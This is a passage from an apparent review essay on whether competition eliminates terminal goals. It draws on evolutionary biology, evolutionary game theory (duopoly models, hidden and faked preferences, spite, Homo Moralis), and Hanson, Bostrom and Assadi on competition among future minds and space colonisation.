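Feelings also seem to guide choices in ways that reasoning alone does not. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) describes an experiment by Antoine Bechara and colleagues in which people drew cards from four decks. Two decks paid well but sometimes caused losses so large that players who kept choosing them lost money on average. Healthy players began to avoid these decks before they could explain why, and their skin showed signs of unease as they considered them. Players with damage to one part of the frontal lobes showed no such signs, and kept choosing the losing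 decks even after they understood why they should avoid them.

### Why a taste for food can beat a wish for descendants

An animal that wanted only descendants would have trouble learning how to get them. Suppose 60 per cent of children survive on one diet and 50 per cent on another. A parent who raises three children on each diet will see more survivors on the worse one about a quarter of the time, and equal numbers about 30 per cent of the time. The parent also sees these results only after raising the children, when it is probably too late to switch diets.

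Robson argues that an animal should judge its choices by something it can observe often, such as how much it eats. How much it enjoys each amount of food depends on what happened to a great many ancestors, which makes up for how few offspring it will have itself. He compares this with the chess computer Deep Blue, which could not search to the end of the game, so it gave points for pieces and positions. A program that collects such points wins far more often than one that looks only for checkmate a few moves ahead, even though points don't decide the game.

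Robson gave the idea a mathematical form in a second paper, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001). He studied individuals who repeatedly choose between gambles with unknown odds. If an individual's utility function values each outcome by its expected number of offspring, the individual can adapt to any such gamble with a simple rule of thumb and no beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that does as well as this one for every set of odds makes an individual behave as if it had that utility function.

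Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, worked out when an animal should enjoy eating for its own sake. In their model, an animal comes across food that it can take or leave. It will breed successfully with probability p if it eats and with probability q if it does not. It never learns either number for certain. It receives a clue about each, and has to turn both clues into estimates by the same rule. Let Δ = p − q be the real gain from eating and δ the animal's estimate of it. Successful breeding is worth 1 to the animal, and the act of eating is worth a further y. The animal eats whenever

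y + δ > 0

Selection favours the value of y that produces the most successes, and this value satisfies

E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0

When the animal is exactly undecided about whether to eat, eating should on average make no difference to its chances. If it reads its clues correctly, an estimated gain of zero means a real gain of zero, so the best y is zero. An animal that fully understood its world would eat only to breed, and it would do strictly better than one with a taste for food.

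An animal that misjudges its world does better with a taste for food. In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, the chance of breeding successfully with food, p, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal knows it exactly. The chance without food, q, is always one third, but the animal's clue about q is pure noise, spread evenly from 0 to 1. The animal therefore tends to overrate its chances without food, and the best correction is a taste for food of strength y = 1/3. It breeds successfully 50.0 per cent of the time with no taste for food and 52.5 per cent with the best taste. If it knew q, it would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time with no taste for food.

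On this account, the strength of a drive depends more on how badly the animal misjudges an action's consequences than on how valuable the action is. An animal that likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it needs no separate taste for courtship. An overwhelming urge works best when the animal's judgement is almost worthless. For example, a person can hold off blinking for only a few seconds, and Samuelson and Swinkels remark that people are unlikely ever to have reliable information that holding off would be a good idea.

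Better knowledge could also lead an animal to eat what it needs, but mutation cannot easily supply it. A small mutation can make an animal like carrots slightly more, and selection will preserve the change if it helps. A built-in understanding of vitamin A and its effects on health would take far more trial and error to evolve. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, describe a similar division of knowledge, in which a long evolutionary history has established that food is good for the animal, while the animal knows where to find some today.

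Limits on feeling, as well as limits on knowledge, affect which goals selection favours. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), Luis Rayo and Gary Becker assumed that happiness has a highest and a lowest level, and that people can't tell two options apart if the difference in happiness is too small. If one fixed scale had to cover everything from famine to great wealth, most everyday choices would feel the same. Selection therefore favours a scale that is steepest around what a person can currently expect, given their own past and how their peers are doing. People with such a scale want more than they had before and more than their neighbours have, and each success pleases them only for a while. That would help to explain why people want status as an end, which Robson considered an unsettled question in 2001.

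All these models explain drives by their effect on the animal's own choices. A separate, game-theoretic argument is that some drives may also benefit the animal because rivals can see them.

### Simulated creatures with inherited goals

Computer scientists have tested the same idea by letting goals evolve. David Ackley and Michael Littman, in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), built a grid world with plants to eat, trees to hide in and predators to avoid. Each creature inherited two neural networks. One rated the creature's current situation, and its connections stayed fixed for life. The other chose the creature's movements and learned during the creature's life to favor actions that led to better ratings. Ackley and Littman set no target for either network. Creatures that ate enough reproduced, and the others died.

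Populations that could both evolve and learn survived better than populations that could do only one. So creatures with inherited goals did well without any goal of leaving descendants.

Ackley and Littman let one successful population run far past the planned end of the experiment. Early on, selection preserved the genes for useful ratings, such as a liking for plants. Over time, the creatures evolved to approach plants from birth instead of having to learn to. The liking then made little difference to their behaviour, and mutations built up in the genes for it. This comes closer to the loss claim than anything in the experiments on RNA or bacteria, because a goal decayed after the creatures no longer needed it to learn the behaviour.

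In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto searched directly for good goals. They gave a learning program one reward function after another, simulated a lifetime with each, and scored the program by a separate measure of fitness. In one simulated world, the program could eat only when it was not thirsty, and its fitness depended only on how often it ate. The best reward functions also rewarded it for not being thirsty. In another world, food came in boxes, and in one version the boxes held no food for the first half of the program's life. The programs that did best were rewarded for opening boxes anyway, so they had already learned how when the food arrived.

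These programs learned slowly and could not plan far ahead. Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis later found that such extra rewards helped because of limits like these. A program with enough knowledge and computing power does best when its reward is the fitness measure alone. Samuelson and Swinkels had already reached the same result by a different method.

### Low fertility as a test

Birth rates show that human drives no longer lead to many descendants in the environment of rich countries. A population without migration needs about 2.1 children per woman to maintain its size. In South Korea, the number fell from about 6 in 1960 to 0.72 in 2023. South Koreans became far richer over this period, and most of them could have raised more children than their grandparents did, but they spent the money on other things.

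This is hard to explain if people want descendants above all, but easy if they want sex, comfort, status and the company of a few children. The fourth premise of the selection argument, that agents with more resources multiply faster, also fails here, because resources increase an agent's numbers only if it uses them to multiply.

Defenders of the selection argument can reply that two or three generations is too short a time for selection to have much effect. If people differ genetically in how many children they tend to have, those with larger families will contribute more to later generations, and birth rates should recover. How soon this happens depends on the heritability of family size, which is the share of the variation between people that is associated with genetic differences.

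Hans-Peter Kohler, Joseph Rodgers and Kaare Christensen (1999) compared Danish twins and found that genes influenced family size more strongly in generations that were freer to choose it. Felix Tropf and colleagues (2015) studied British and Dutch women and attributed about 10 per cent of the variation in number of children to common genetic variants. Iain Mathieson and colleagues (2023) used data from more than 780,000 people to identify 43 regions of the genome associated with number of children or childlessness.

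A rough calculation shows how quickly selection could work. Suppose people have 1.5 children on average, with a variance of 1.5. Someone with four children appears four times in a list of the next generation's parents, while someone with none doesn't appear. The average family size on that list is higher than the average in the whole population by

variance / mean = 1.5 / 1.5 = 1 child

The next generation inherits a fraction of this difference equal to the heritability. If heritability is 0.1, average family size rises by 0.1 children per generation, so it takes about six generations, or 180 years, to rise from 1.5 to 2.1. With a heritability of 0.2, it takes about 90 years. Jason Collins and Lionel Page (2019) put heritable fertility into a population model and concluded that the United Nations had underestimated future world population for this reason.

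The recovery may not arrive on schedule. Birth rates in South Korea fell by more than two children per generation, over ten times the gain in the calculation. Changes in schooling, housing or contraception could easily hide the effect of selection, or change which genes lead to larger families. Parents also pass on some differences in family size through upbringing. The Amish, a religious group in North America, double in number about every 20 years because they have large families and most of their children stay in the church.

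The Amish don't look much like power-maximisers, since they leave school at about 14 and refuse much modern technology for religious reasons. If selection raises birth rates elsewhere, it could do so through many traits, including religious commitment, a strong wish for children, or carelessness with contraception. A wish for children would be a terminal goal closely matched to fitness, and people who had it would use their wealth to raise families instead of accumulating it.

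### How far biology supports the three claims

Biology offers little support for the claim that long-run competition removes terminal goals. RNA and bacteria lost functions, but they had no goals to lose, and animals that evolved brains gained terminal goals. The simulated population that Ackley and Littman followed is a partial exception, because its goals decayed when fixed behaviour could replace them. This should happen mainly to agents whose surroundings stay the same for a very long time.

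The replacement claim fits the evidence better, though animals do not resemble Carlsmith's locusts. Many of the things animals pursue began as aids to reproduction, but they are separate goals, and an animal can get enough of most of them. A lion that has just eaten a zebra, for example, will generally rest rather than hunt again.

Drives of this kind suit creatures whose goals change by random mutation and whose lives are too short for them to learn what leads to descendants. An agent that could edit its successors directly would not have to wait for lucky mutations. If it could also judge a diet by the pooled experience of a million copies, instead of by how six children fared, it would have less need for a built-in taste for food or safety to correct its mistakes. Samuelson and Swinkels proved that an animal that fully understands its world does best if it wants only descendants, so the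 biological case for many terminal goals weakens as agents become better informed. This is probably the strongest biological support for the replacement claim.

The proof doesn't settle the matter, because the animal in the model makes one choice and then succeeds or fails, so it can't reproduce first and pursue something else later. Real animals can wait only a little, since any goal they put off for too long dies with them. Biology therefore provides almost no test of the postponement claim, which concerns agents that can wait for centuries or pass their goals intact to their copies.

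## Games in which a fixed goal beats the pursuit of fitness, from 1988

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an animal that understands its world gains nothing from a taste for food, but no other animal in the model reacts to what it wants. When others do react to an agent's goals, even a perfectly informed agent can do better with a goal other than its own fitness.

Suppose a farmer's neighbour lets his goats into her field, where they eat £200 worth of barley. Taking him to court would cost her £500. If she cares only about money, she will put up with the loss, and a neighbour who knows this will leave the gate open every year. If he knows she would gladly pay £500 for revenge, he will keep the gate shut, and she will never have to pay.

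*What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2002) traces this idea back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling, who discussed the value of such commitments in 1960. Robert Frank argued in 1987 and 1988 that emotions can also act as commitments. An angry person does not work out whether revenge is worth the money, and people who know this treat her more carefully.

In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari turned the idea into a method now called the indirect evolutionary approach. Standard evolutionary game theory assumes that each individual always plays one action, and the more successful actions spread. In the indirect approach, individuals inherit preferences and choose whatever action best satisfies them. The material payoff from those actions, such as food or money, determines how fast each type multiplies. The farmer's fitness therefore depends on the barley she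 keeps, not on her pleasure in revenge. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, applied the method to people who retaliate even when it is too late to prevent the damage. Mutants with this inclination had more reproductive success.

An agent in these models that wants only its own material payoff corresponds to the power-maximiser of the selection argument.

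### A manager who likes to produce

Two firms sell the same product and have no costs. They produce quantities q1 and q2, and the price is 1 − q1 − q2. Each firm knows what the other wants.

Suppose first that both want only profit. Firm 1 earns q1(1 − q1 − q2), which for any given q2 is highest when

q1 = (1 − q2)/2

By the same reasoning, firm 2 chooses q2 = (1 − q1)/2. Both equations hold only when each firm produces 1/3. The price is then 1/3, and each firm earns 1/9, or 0.111. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could get more of what it wants by changing only its own quantity.

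Now suppose firm 1's manager enjoys producing for its own sake, and values each unit of output at 0.25 on top of the profit. She maximises

q1(1 − q1 − q2) + 0.25 × q1

and so chooses q1 = (1.25 − q2)/2. Firm 2 still wants only profit and chooses q2 = (1 − q1)/2. Putting the second equation into the first gives

q1 = (1.25 − (1 − q1)/2)/2 = 0.375 + q1/4

so q1 is 0.5, q2 is 0.25 and the price is 0.25. Firm 1 earns 0.125 and firm 2 earns 0.0625. These figures are profits alone and leave out the manager's enjoyment. She earns more than a profit-maximiser would because firm 2, knowing that she will produce a lot, cuts its own output from 0.333 to 0.25.

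If such tastes spread, firm 1 will meet rivals that have them too. Let the two managers value a unit of output at w1 and w2. Solving the same pair of equations gives

q1 = (1 + 2w1 − w2)/3

price = (1 − w1 − w2)/3

Firm 1's profit is the product of these two, and it is highest when

w1 = (1 − w2)/4

The best weight against a rival that wants only profit is 0.25, as in the example. The best weight against a rival whose weight is 0.25 is lower, at 0.1875. A weight is the best reply to itself only if w = (1 − w)/4, which gives w = 0.2. When both firms have this weight, each produces 0.4, the price is 0.2, and each earns 0.08.

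Both firms now earn less than two profit-maximisers would, but a profit-maximiser still cannot invade, because it would earn only 0.071 against a rival with a weight of 0.2. Heifetz and colleagues prove that when the two products are imperfect substitutes, the population converges on a single weight, which approaches 0.2 as the products become identical.

### Almost any game, but not any goal

The duopoly is one case of a more general result. According to *What to maximize if you must* (2007), the published version of the paper, an agent in almost every game benefits from some degree of almost any distortion of its true payoff. So when more successful types multiply faster, the population does not converge on agents that want only their material payoff.

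The proof compares two effects of a slight distortion. The agent chooses a slightly wrong action, which loses it very little because it starts at the top of its profit curve, where the curve is flat. The rival also changes its action, which usually affects the agent's profit much more. In the duopoly, a weight of 0.01 would lower firm 1's profit by 0.000025 if firm 2 did not react. Because firm 2 does react, firm 1 ends up 0.0011 better off, a gain more than 40 times as large as that loss.

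The theorem applies to strategic interactions in which agents can adjust their actions by small amounts. If nobody's payoff depends on what anyone else does, as in the market models where no trader can influence another, a distortion can only harm the agent who has it. If agents have only a few actions to choose from, a slight distortion may not change what they do, in which case it neither helps nor harms them.

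"Some degree" can also be negative. If the baker who would rather be sailing counts each unit of output as a cost of 0.25, her rival in the duopoly responds by expanding, and her profit falls from 0.111 to 0.069.

Her reluctance could be an advantage in a different market. Suppose that each firm sets a price instead of a quantity, and sells 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. Two profit-maximisers would each charge 0.667 and earn 0.444. Under Heifetz and colleagues' formula, which also covers this case, the population settles on a liking for high prices, with a weight of 0.091. Each firm then charges 0.727, sells a little less, and earns 0.463. Both gain because a manager who is slow to cut prices leads her rival to keep its prices up.

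This is a serious problem for the claim that pure power-maximisers must win, because in these games they lose to agents that also want something else. It gives much less support to the hope that human goals in general will survive. In each market, only one taste at one strength survives, and which taste it is depends on how the firms compete.

### Hidden preferences

The results so far require the rival to know what the manager wants. If firm 2 cannot tell, it will keep producing 1/3, as it would against an ordinary firm. A manager with a weight of 0.25 then produces 0.458, the price drops to 0.208, and she earns 0.095 instead of the 0.111 she would earn by maximizing profit.

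Three papers established this limit in general terms. In *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) studied a society that divides into many groups whose members cannot see each other's preferences. They found that preferences aimed only at one's own material payoff are locally stable in essentially any standard environment, so a few mutants with other preferences cannot displace them. Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya reached a similar conclusion the same year and extended it with Eddie Dekel in 2007. When preferences are hidden and matching is random, the population ends up behaving as if everyone maximised material payoff, though individuals may still want other things if those wants lead to the same actions.

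Partial visibility gives intermediate results. If two firms with identical products see each other's preferences with probability p, the formula of Heifetz and colleagues puts the surviving weight at

w = 2p/(9 + p)

This gives 0.2 when the firms always see each other's preferences, 0.105 when they see them half the time, and 0.022 when they see them one time in ten.

Rare signals of an opponent's preferences can matter more than these numbers suggest. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that some stable outcomes can break down if agents occasionally get a signal that fully reveals those preferences, however seldom it comes. Imagine a population that uses a poor technical standard only because everyone else does. Mutants could use the poor standard with strangers, losing nothing, and gain a little by switching to a better one whenever they recognise each other. Pardo (2017) showed in *A note on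 "Evolution of Preferences"* that this effect depends on the quality of the signal. If the signal carries almost no information, every outcome in which a deviator would strictly lose remains stable, no matter how often the signal arrives.

### Faking a goal, or doing without one

The manager could earn more by deceiving her rival. If firm 2 believes she wants output and cuts its own quantity to 0.25, her most profitable quantity is 0.375, which earns her 0.141. An agent that wanted only profit would therefore benefit from appearing to want output. But if any agent could fake this at no cost, rivals would ignore the appearance, and actually wanting output would no longer be an advantage.

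Frank answered that being able to fake has a disadvantage. People blush after lying because the reaction is automatic, and the same kind of automatic reaction helps them in sudden danger. A mutant who could control these reactions would lie more successfully but react more slowly to a predator.

Heifetz and colleagues put such a cost into the duopoly. Each firm displays a taste that may differ from its real one, and pays c times the square of the difference. When the products are identical and c is 1, their formula gives a real weight of 0.163 and a displayed weight of 0.204. When c is 0.1, the real weight falls to 0.062 and the displayed weight rises to 0.215. Lowering the cost of deception therefore moves firms' real tastes closer to pure profit-maximisation and their displayed tastes further from it.

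Software agents that could read each other's code might have less room to deceive. But they could also show each other that they are bound by a rule, and then they may not need a fixed goal. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton object that indirect evolutionary models artificially restrict what agents can do. The models assume that agents always play a Nash equilibrium given their own preferences, which leaves out most of the rules an agent could follow.

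In the duopoly, a firm that wants only profit but has visibly bound itself to produce 0.5 earns the same 0.125 as the manager who loves production. It could also commit to producing 0.25 if the other firm does, and otherwise enough to drive the price to zero. A rival that sees this commitment in advance earns 0.125 by complying and nothing by refusing. So a power-maximiser that can reliably bind itself can get the benefits of commitment without acquiring a new goal.

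A goal still has an advantage over a rule because it can guide an agent in situations nobody wrote instructions for. Schelling's argument supports terminal goals most strongly for agents like people, who show their feelings involuntarily and can't easily prove that they will follow a rule.

### Spite among a few competitors

The manager with the hidden taste earned 0.095 instead of 0.111, but her rival firm still produced 1/3 and earned only 0.069 at the lower price. Her type will grow as a share of the population if these two firms are all of it, but will shrink if thousands of other pairs of firms are earning 0.111 each.

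This is the spite that Schaffer described, in which a firm harms itself but harms its competitors more. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, set out how to find the behaviour that selection favours in such cases. They replace each player's payoff with its relative payoff, which is its own payoff minus its opponent's. In the duopoly, firm 1's relative payoff is

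(q1 − q2)(1 − q1 − q2)

Whatever firm 2 does, this is highest when q1 = 0.5. Firm 2 faces the same problem, so both produce 0.5, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. Selection has then favoured the firms that fall behind least, and the survivors have no profits to grow with. This case does not fit the selection argument, in which winners accumulate resources.

The effect fades quickly in larger populations, because an agent that harms one opponent leaves all its other competitors unharmed. Suppose N firms meet in random pairs and cannot see each other's preferences. The stable output is

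q = 1/(3 − 1/(N − 1))

In a population of two, each firm produces 0.5. This falls to 0.346 in a population of ten and 0.334 in a population of a hundred, which is almost the same as for ordinary profit-maximisers. Spite would therefore matter most in a contest among a few very large powers.

Some small contests have no stable behaviour, meaning that no single way of behaving is safe from invasion, however long the competition lasts. Duersch and colleagues show that this happens when the relative payoffs form a generalised version of rock-paper-scissors, in which each action loses to some other action.

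### Agents that meet their own kind

The results on hidden preferences assume that agents meet at random. In practice people deal more often with relatives, neighbours and members of their own religion, who tend to share their values. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) showed that if agents with similar preferences meet more often than they would at random, a partly moral preference can be stable even when other agents can't see it.

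Let π(x, y) be the material payoff to an agent that does x while its partner does y. Alger and Weibull's moral agent maximises

(1 − k) × π(x, y) + k × π(x, x)

The first part is the agent's own payoff. The second is the payoff it would get if its partner acted the same way. The number k is the agent's degree of morality. At k = 0 the agent is selfish, and at k = 1 it follows a version of Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could want everyone to follow.

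The stable degree of morality equals the index of assortativity, which for a rare type is the probability of meeting its own kind. If children copy their values from one of their two parents at random, a child with a rare value shares it with a given sibling half the time, so the index among siblings is 1/2.

The reason lies in the average payoff of a rare mutant that does x in a population that does y. With an index of k, the mutant meets its own kind with probability k and earns π(x, x). Otherwise it earns π(x, y). Its average payoff is therefore the expression that the moral agent maximises. If the residents' action already maximises that expression, no mutant that acts differently can earn more than they do.

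In the duopoly, firms with a degree of morality k each produce 1/(3 + k). With k = 1/2, each produces 0.286 and earns 0.122, more than each of two profit-maximisers would earn. A rare profit-maximiser earns 0.127 when it meets a moral firm, but half the time it meets another profit-maximiser and earns 0.108. Its average of 0.118 is below the moral firms' 0.122, so it does not spread. Unlike the managers who enjoy producing, moral firms restrain their output, which raises the profits of both firms when they meet.

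In a longer version of the paper, Alger and Weibull (2012) compare their model with laboratory experiments. In one common design, volunteers can keep their money or pay it into a shared fund, and a selfish player would pay in nothing. Jennifer Zelmer's survey of such experiments found that people contributed 38 per cent of their money on average. This is consistent with a moderate degree of morality, but also with ordinary kindness or a concern for reputation, and it gives little information about how the preference evolved.

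In Alger and Weibull's account, moral agents are stable only against mutants that act differently. A mutant with entirely different aims that takes the same actions earns the same payoff, so selection does not remove it. When an agent's payoff does not depend on what others do, every degree of morality leads to the same choice, so all degrees can persist together. Competition can therefore determine how agents behave without determining what they want, and the postponement claim relies on this possibility.

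## Hanson and Bostrom on competition among future minds, 1998 to 2004

Economists and biologists built their selection models to explain existing firms, traders and animals. In the late 1990s a few writers began applying the same reasoning to future minds, whose competition could last for millions of years. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) used it to explain why nobody has seen any sign of aliens.

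Some astronomers had already proposed explanations based on selection. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves with their own weapons. In 1984, Michael Papagiannis argued that the distances between stars limit material growth, so only civilisations that gave up such growth for non-material goals would survive. Hanson reached the opposite conclusion with a model in which the frontier of settlement ends up occupied by colonists who care mainly about staying on it.

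### The race for empty stars

In Hanson's model, a ship called a seed lands at an unoccupied star and founds a colony. The colony grows for a while and then puts all its resources into launching more seeds. Most of these break down or hit dust on the way, and the survivors found new colonies. Nobody enforces property rights in empty stars, so each one belongs to whoever lands first. Colonies differ in what they value and act independently, and technology has stopped improving.

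Each colony decides how long to grow, how fast and how sturdy to make its seeds, and how far to send them. Selection acts on average speed, including the time spent at each stop. After a long enough race, the colonists at the front are those who make

x / T

as large as possible while satisfying

R(T − x/v) / (C × A) ≥ 1

Here x is the distance from one colony to the next, T is the time from one landing to the next, and v is the speed of a seed in flight. The colony therefore has T − x/v years to grow, and R is the amount of resources it can put into seeds by then. C is the amount each seed takes, and A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to arrive.

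The left-hand side of the condition is the average number of new colonies that each colony founds. If it falls below one, the line dies out. It can't stay above one at the front, because colonists with descendants to spare could launch sooner or fly further, and those who did would pull ahead. At a stable front, each colony therefore founds exactly one new colony on average, and reaching the new site uses up everything the parent colony has grown.

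Hanson's colonists cannot keep resources for anything but colonization, but a rough calculation shows what would happen if some did. Suppose a colony can launch 1,000 seeds after 500 years, its seeds fly at a tenth of the speed of light, and one in 1,000 survives a flight of 100 light years. Its descendants then advance 100 light years every 1,500 years. A second group uses half its resources for parks and concerts, so it launches 500 seeds and needs one in 500 to survive. If the danger is the same all along the route, its seeds can fly only 90 light years at a time, which lowers its average speed by 3.6 per cent. That is enough to lose the frontier, because after a million years the second group is about 2,400 light years behind, and its rivals reached the stars around it some 36,000 years earlier.

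Some colonists fall behind through bad luck, and Hanson assumes they keep their ancestors' preferences. They have unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep up with the wave, but they value anything that would leave them further behind less. They therefore hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations. In Becker's growth model, the most patient household eventually stops saving and lives on its income, but Hanson's colonists never reach that point while there are empty stars ahead.

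### What the first wave leaves

Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. Frontier colonists want only resources that support rapid growth, and capturing most of a star's light might take too long to be worthwhile. A wave could therefore have passed our part of the galaxy and left behind the unused starlight that astronomers see.

This makes the model weaker evidence for the replacement claim, because settlers with other aims could follow more slowly and live on what the first wave ignored. Hanson calls his neglect of such slower waves perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. He calculates that a second wave from the same origin, travelling at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, would cover about half the volume. In an email discussion that March, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders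 between regions. Hanson (1998) replied that he doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, though someone would have to work out a model to be sure.

Selection also needs many generations. With hops of 100 light years, a line of colonies takes 1,000 generations to cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide, and faster variants can appear in any generation. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe, contrasts this with long-range settlement, in which a civilisation sends ships directly to very distant targets. That takes few generations, so competition has much less opportunity to change the settlers' values.

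### Outsourcers and joyless workers

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) applied the selection argument to people and their descendants. He argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution will probably continue to produce good things because it has already produced minds, language and culture. He thought past progress gives little reason for confidence, but he did not claim to know that the future would be bad.

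His first scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, involves uploads, computer emulations of scanned human brains. An upload that needs to do its accounts finds it cheaper to rent an arithmetic module than to do the sums itself, and later it rents modules for language and even for decisions about its personal life. Uploads that keep these abilities, like people who knit their own cardigans, are less efficient than their rivals and are outcompeted. The result could be a rich and technically brilliant society with no conscious beings to benefit from it. Bostrom concedes that the most efficient bundle of abilities might be roughly a human mind, but he sees no strong reason to count on this.

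In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers may still be conscious, but they have no time for humour, love, sport or anything else that people enjoy for its own sake. They do dull, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for agents that keep consciousness and such interests, and contrasts them with fitness-maximisers. Most people today are not fitness-maximisers, as low birth rates show, though Bostrom thinks people would probably evolve to fit modern conditions if technology and society stopped changing.

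Uploads could change much faster because they can copy themselves. If an upload and its copies doubled in number every day, there would be more than eight billion of them after 33 days. Bostrom points out that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light gains resources only as a power of time, while an unrestricted population grows exponentially. Average income would then fall until uploads could no longer afford to copy themselves, leaving little income for hobbies.

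Hanson (2003) argued more generally in an email that, unless someone controls the whole universe, the only natural preferences in the long run are those that lead to the most progeny. A preference can lead to many descendants without being a preference for descendants, as the Amish show. Hanson's claim therefore supports the replacement claim only if a direct desire for descendants produces more of them than other preferences do. Samuelson and Swinkels's proof gives some reason to expect this of well-informed agents.

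### Why display may stop protecting play

Evolution has favoured many activities that look useless. People already did some of them in the Stone Age, so modern wealth cannot fully explain them. According to Bostrom, such activities can survive because they are hard-to-fake signals. A peacock with a huge tail shows that he is fit enough to survive with it, and a person who tells good jokes or throws lavish parties may show intelligence or wealth.

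He gives several reasons to doubt that this will continue. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads don't need to reproduce. Auditors might also be able to inspect a mind directly, just as lenders today check a borrower's bank statements rather than his Rolex. Even if costly signals survive, they may not be worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

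### Changing what is fit

Eudaemonic agents might survive but hold a shrinking share of a growing total. Bostrom counts this as a disaster too, because fitness-maximisers would use up matter and energy that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. He also notes that some eudaemonic agents might survive a struggle only by permanently suppressing their inclinations, which is an early version of the postponement claim.

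One remedy Bostrom considers is for a society to try to prevent fitness-maximisers from arising. Error-correcting codes could stop random copying mistakes, but minds also change as they learn and acquire new abilities. Some people alive today would also gladly make many copies of themselves if they could.

The alternative is to change which traits are fit, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising human-like minds. If only one country did this, it would become less productive, and countries without the policy would outgrow it. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, since it would have no outside competitors. It could be a world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforces itself. He warns that creating one could increase the risk of a permanent global tyranny.

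This conclusion depends on his assumption that eudaemonic living lowers output. If minds with friends and hobbies did better work, a country that subsidised them would not fall behind.

### Waste that everyone regrets, and values that lose

Bostrom's paper describes two kinds of bad outcome. In one passage, a million people want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, but each person's contribution would make almost no difference. Nobody contributes, the eudaemonic agents disappear, and everyone wishes they had all contributed. In the outsourcing scenario, agents of one kind displace agents of another, and the winners have no reason to wish for a different result.

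Suppose two groups that want to build homes race for a region containing 100 units of resources, and each burns some fraction of what it captures as fuel. The group that burns the larger fraction arrives first and takes everything, and if the fractions are equal, they split the region. If both burn 10 per cent, each captures 50 units and has 45 left to build with. But if one burns 11 per cent instead, it captures all 100 and has 89 left, so each group keeps raising its fraction to beat the other until almost nothing is left to build with. Both would be better off with an enforceable agreement to burn 10 per cent.

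A group that wanted only to hold territory, like Carlsmith's locusts, would have no reason to sign an agreement that gave it half the region. It could take the whole region by burning all its resources, because builders who matched it would have nothing left to build with.

Hanson's model could therefore describe either outcome. If the colonists still want to live well when they arrive, they are all wasting resources they would rather save. If selection has left only colonists who value the frontier itself, as he suggests, coordination would have to begin before those colonists took over. Hanson (2008) makes a similar point in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, writing that our descendants' "personalities" will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

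Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* brought these ideas to a much wider audience, but it does not separate the elimination of a value from waste shared by all competitors. In his description of the trap, quoted on the discussion site LessWrong, competitors get a chance to sacrifice some other value for an advantage. Those who take it prosper and those who refuse die out, until everyone has about the same relative status as before but is worse off. The dying out eliminates a value, while the resulting loss to equal competitors is shared waste. Alexander's examples also mix the two outcomes. They include arms races, in which both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, and cancer, with which negotiation is impossible.

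*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are entirely selfish. It suggests that niceness would win if people were only 95 per cent selfish. A little generosity could well help people keep agreements that benefit them all, but not for long if generous people steadily lost ground to selfish ones, as the selection argument suggests they might.

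### Will humanity choose its future?

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. The definition excludes competition that someone sets up on purpose, such as a market or an election, and compromises that leave everyone slightly dissatisfied.

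His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming produced more food from the same land and so supported larger populations, which tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

Competition could produce an evolutionary future by making certain practices permanently advantageous, even if people dislike them. It could also change what agents value, in which case ending the competition later would not undo the change. Assadi, citing a 2021 post by Hanson, suggests that goals that no longer help their owners might disappear, much as whales lost their feet.

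Many inefficient practices survive today. Assadi gives the example of countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. He offers two reasons why the freedom to keep such practices may be temporary. First, incomes are far above subsistence because economies have grown faster than populations, and physical limits must eventually stop that growth. Second, technology now changes so fast that selection has little time to favour the institutions best suited to any one stage. If technology stops advancing, selection will have enough time to do so.

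Three things could still prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many independent powers, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack. Assadi argues that it is hard to see how anything else could. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. He adds that the result must be reduced to allow for the chance that humanity goes extinct or loses control to AI first. Someone who gives each safeguard an even chance gets a lower bound of 12.5 per cent before that reduction. To bring it below 1 per cent with equal odds for each, they would have to be about 79 per cent sure of every one. The formula gives a true lower bound only if competition without these safeguards is certain to lead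 somewhere that almost nobody would choose, and Assadi does not prove this.

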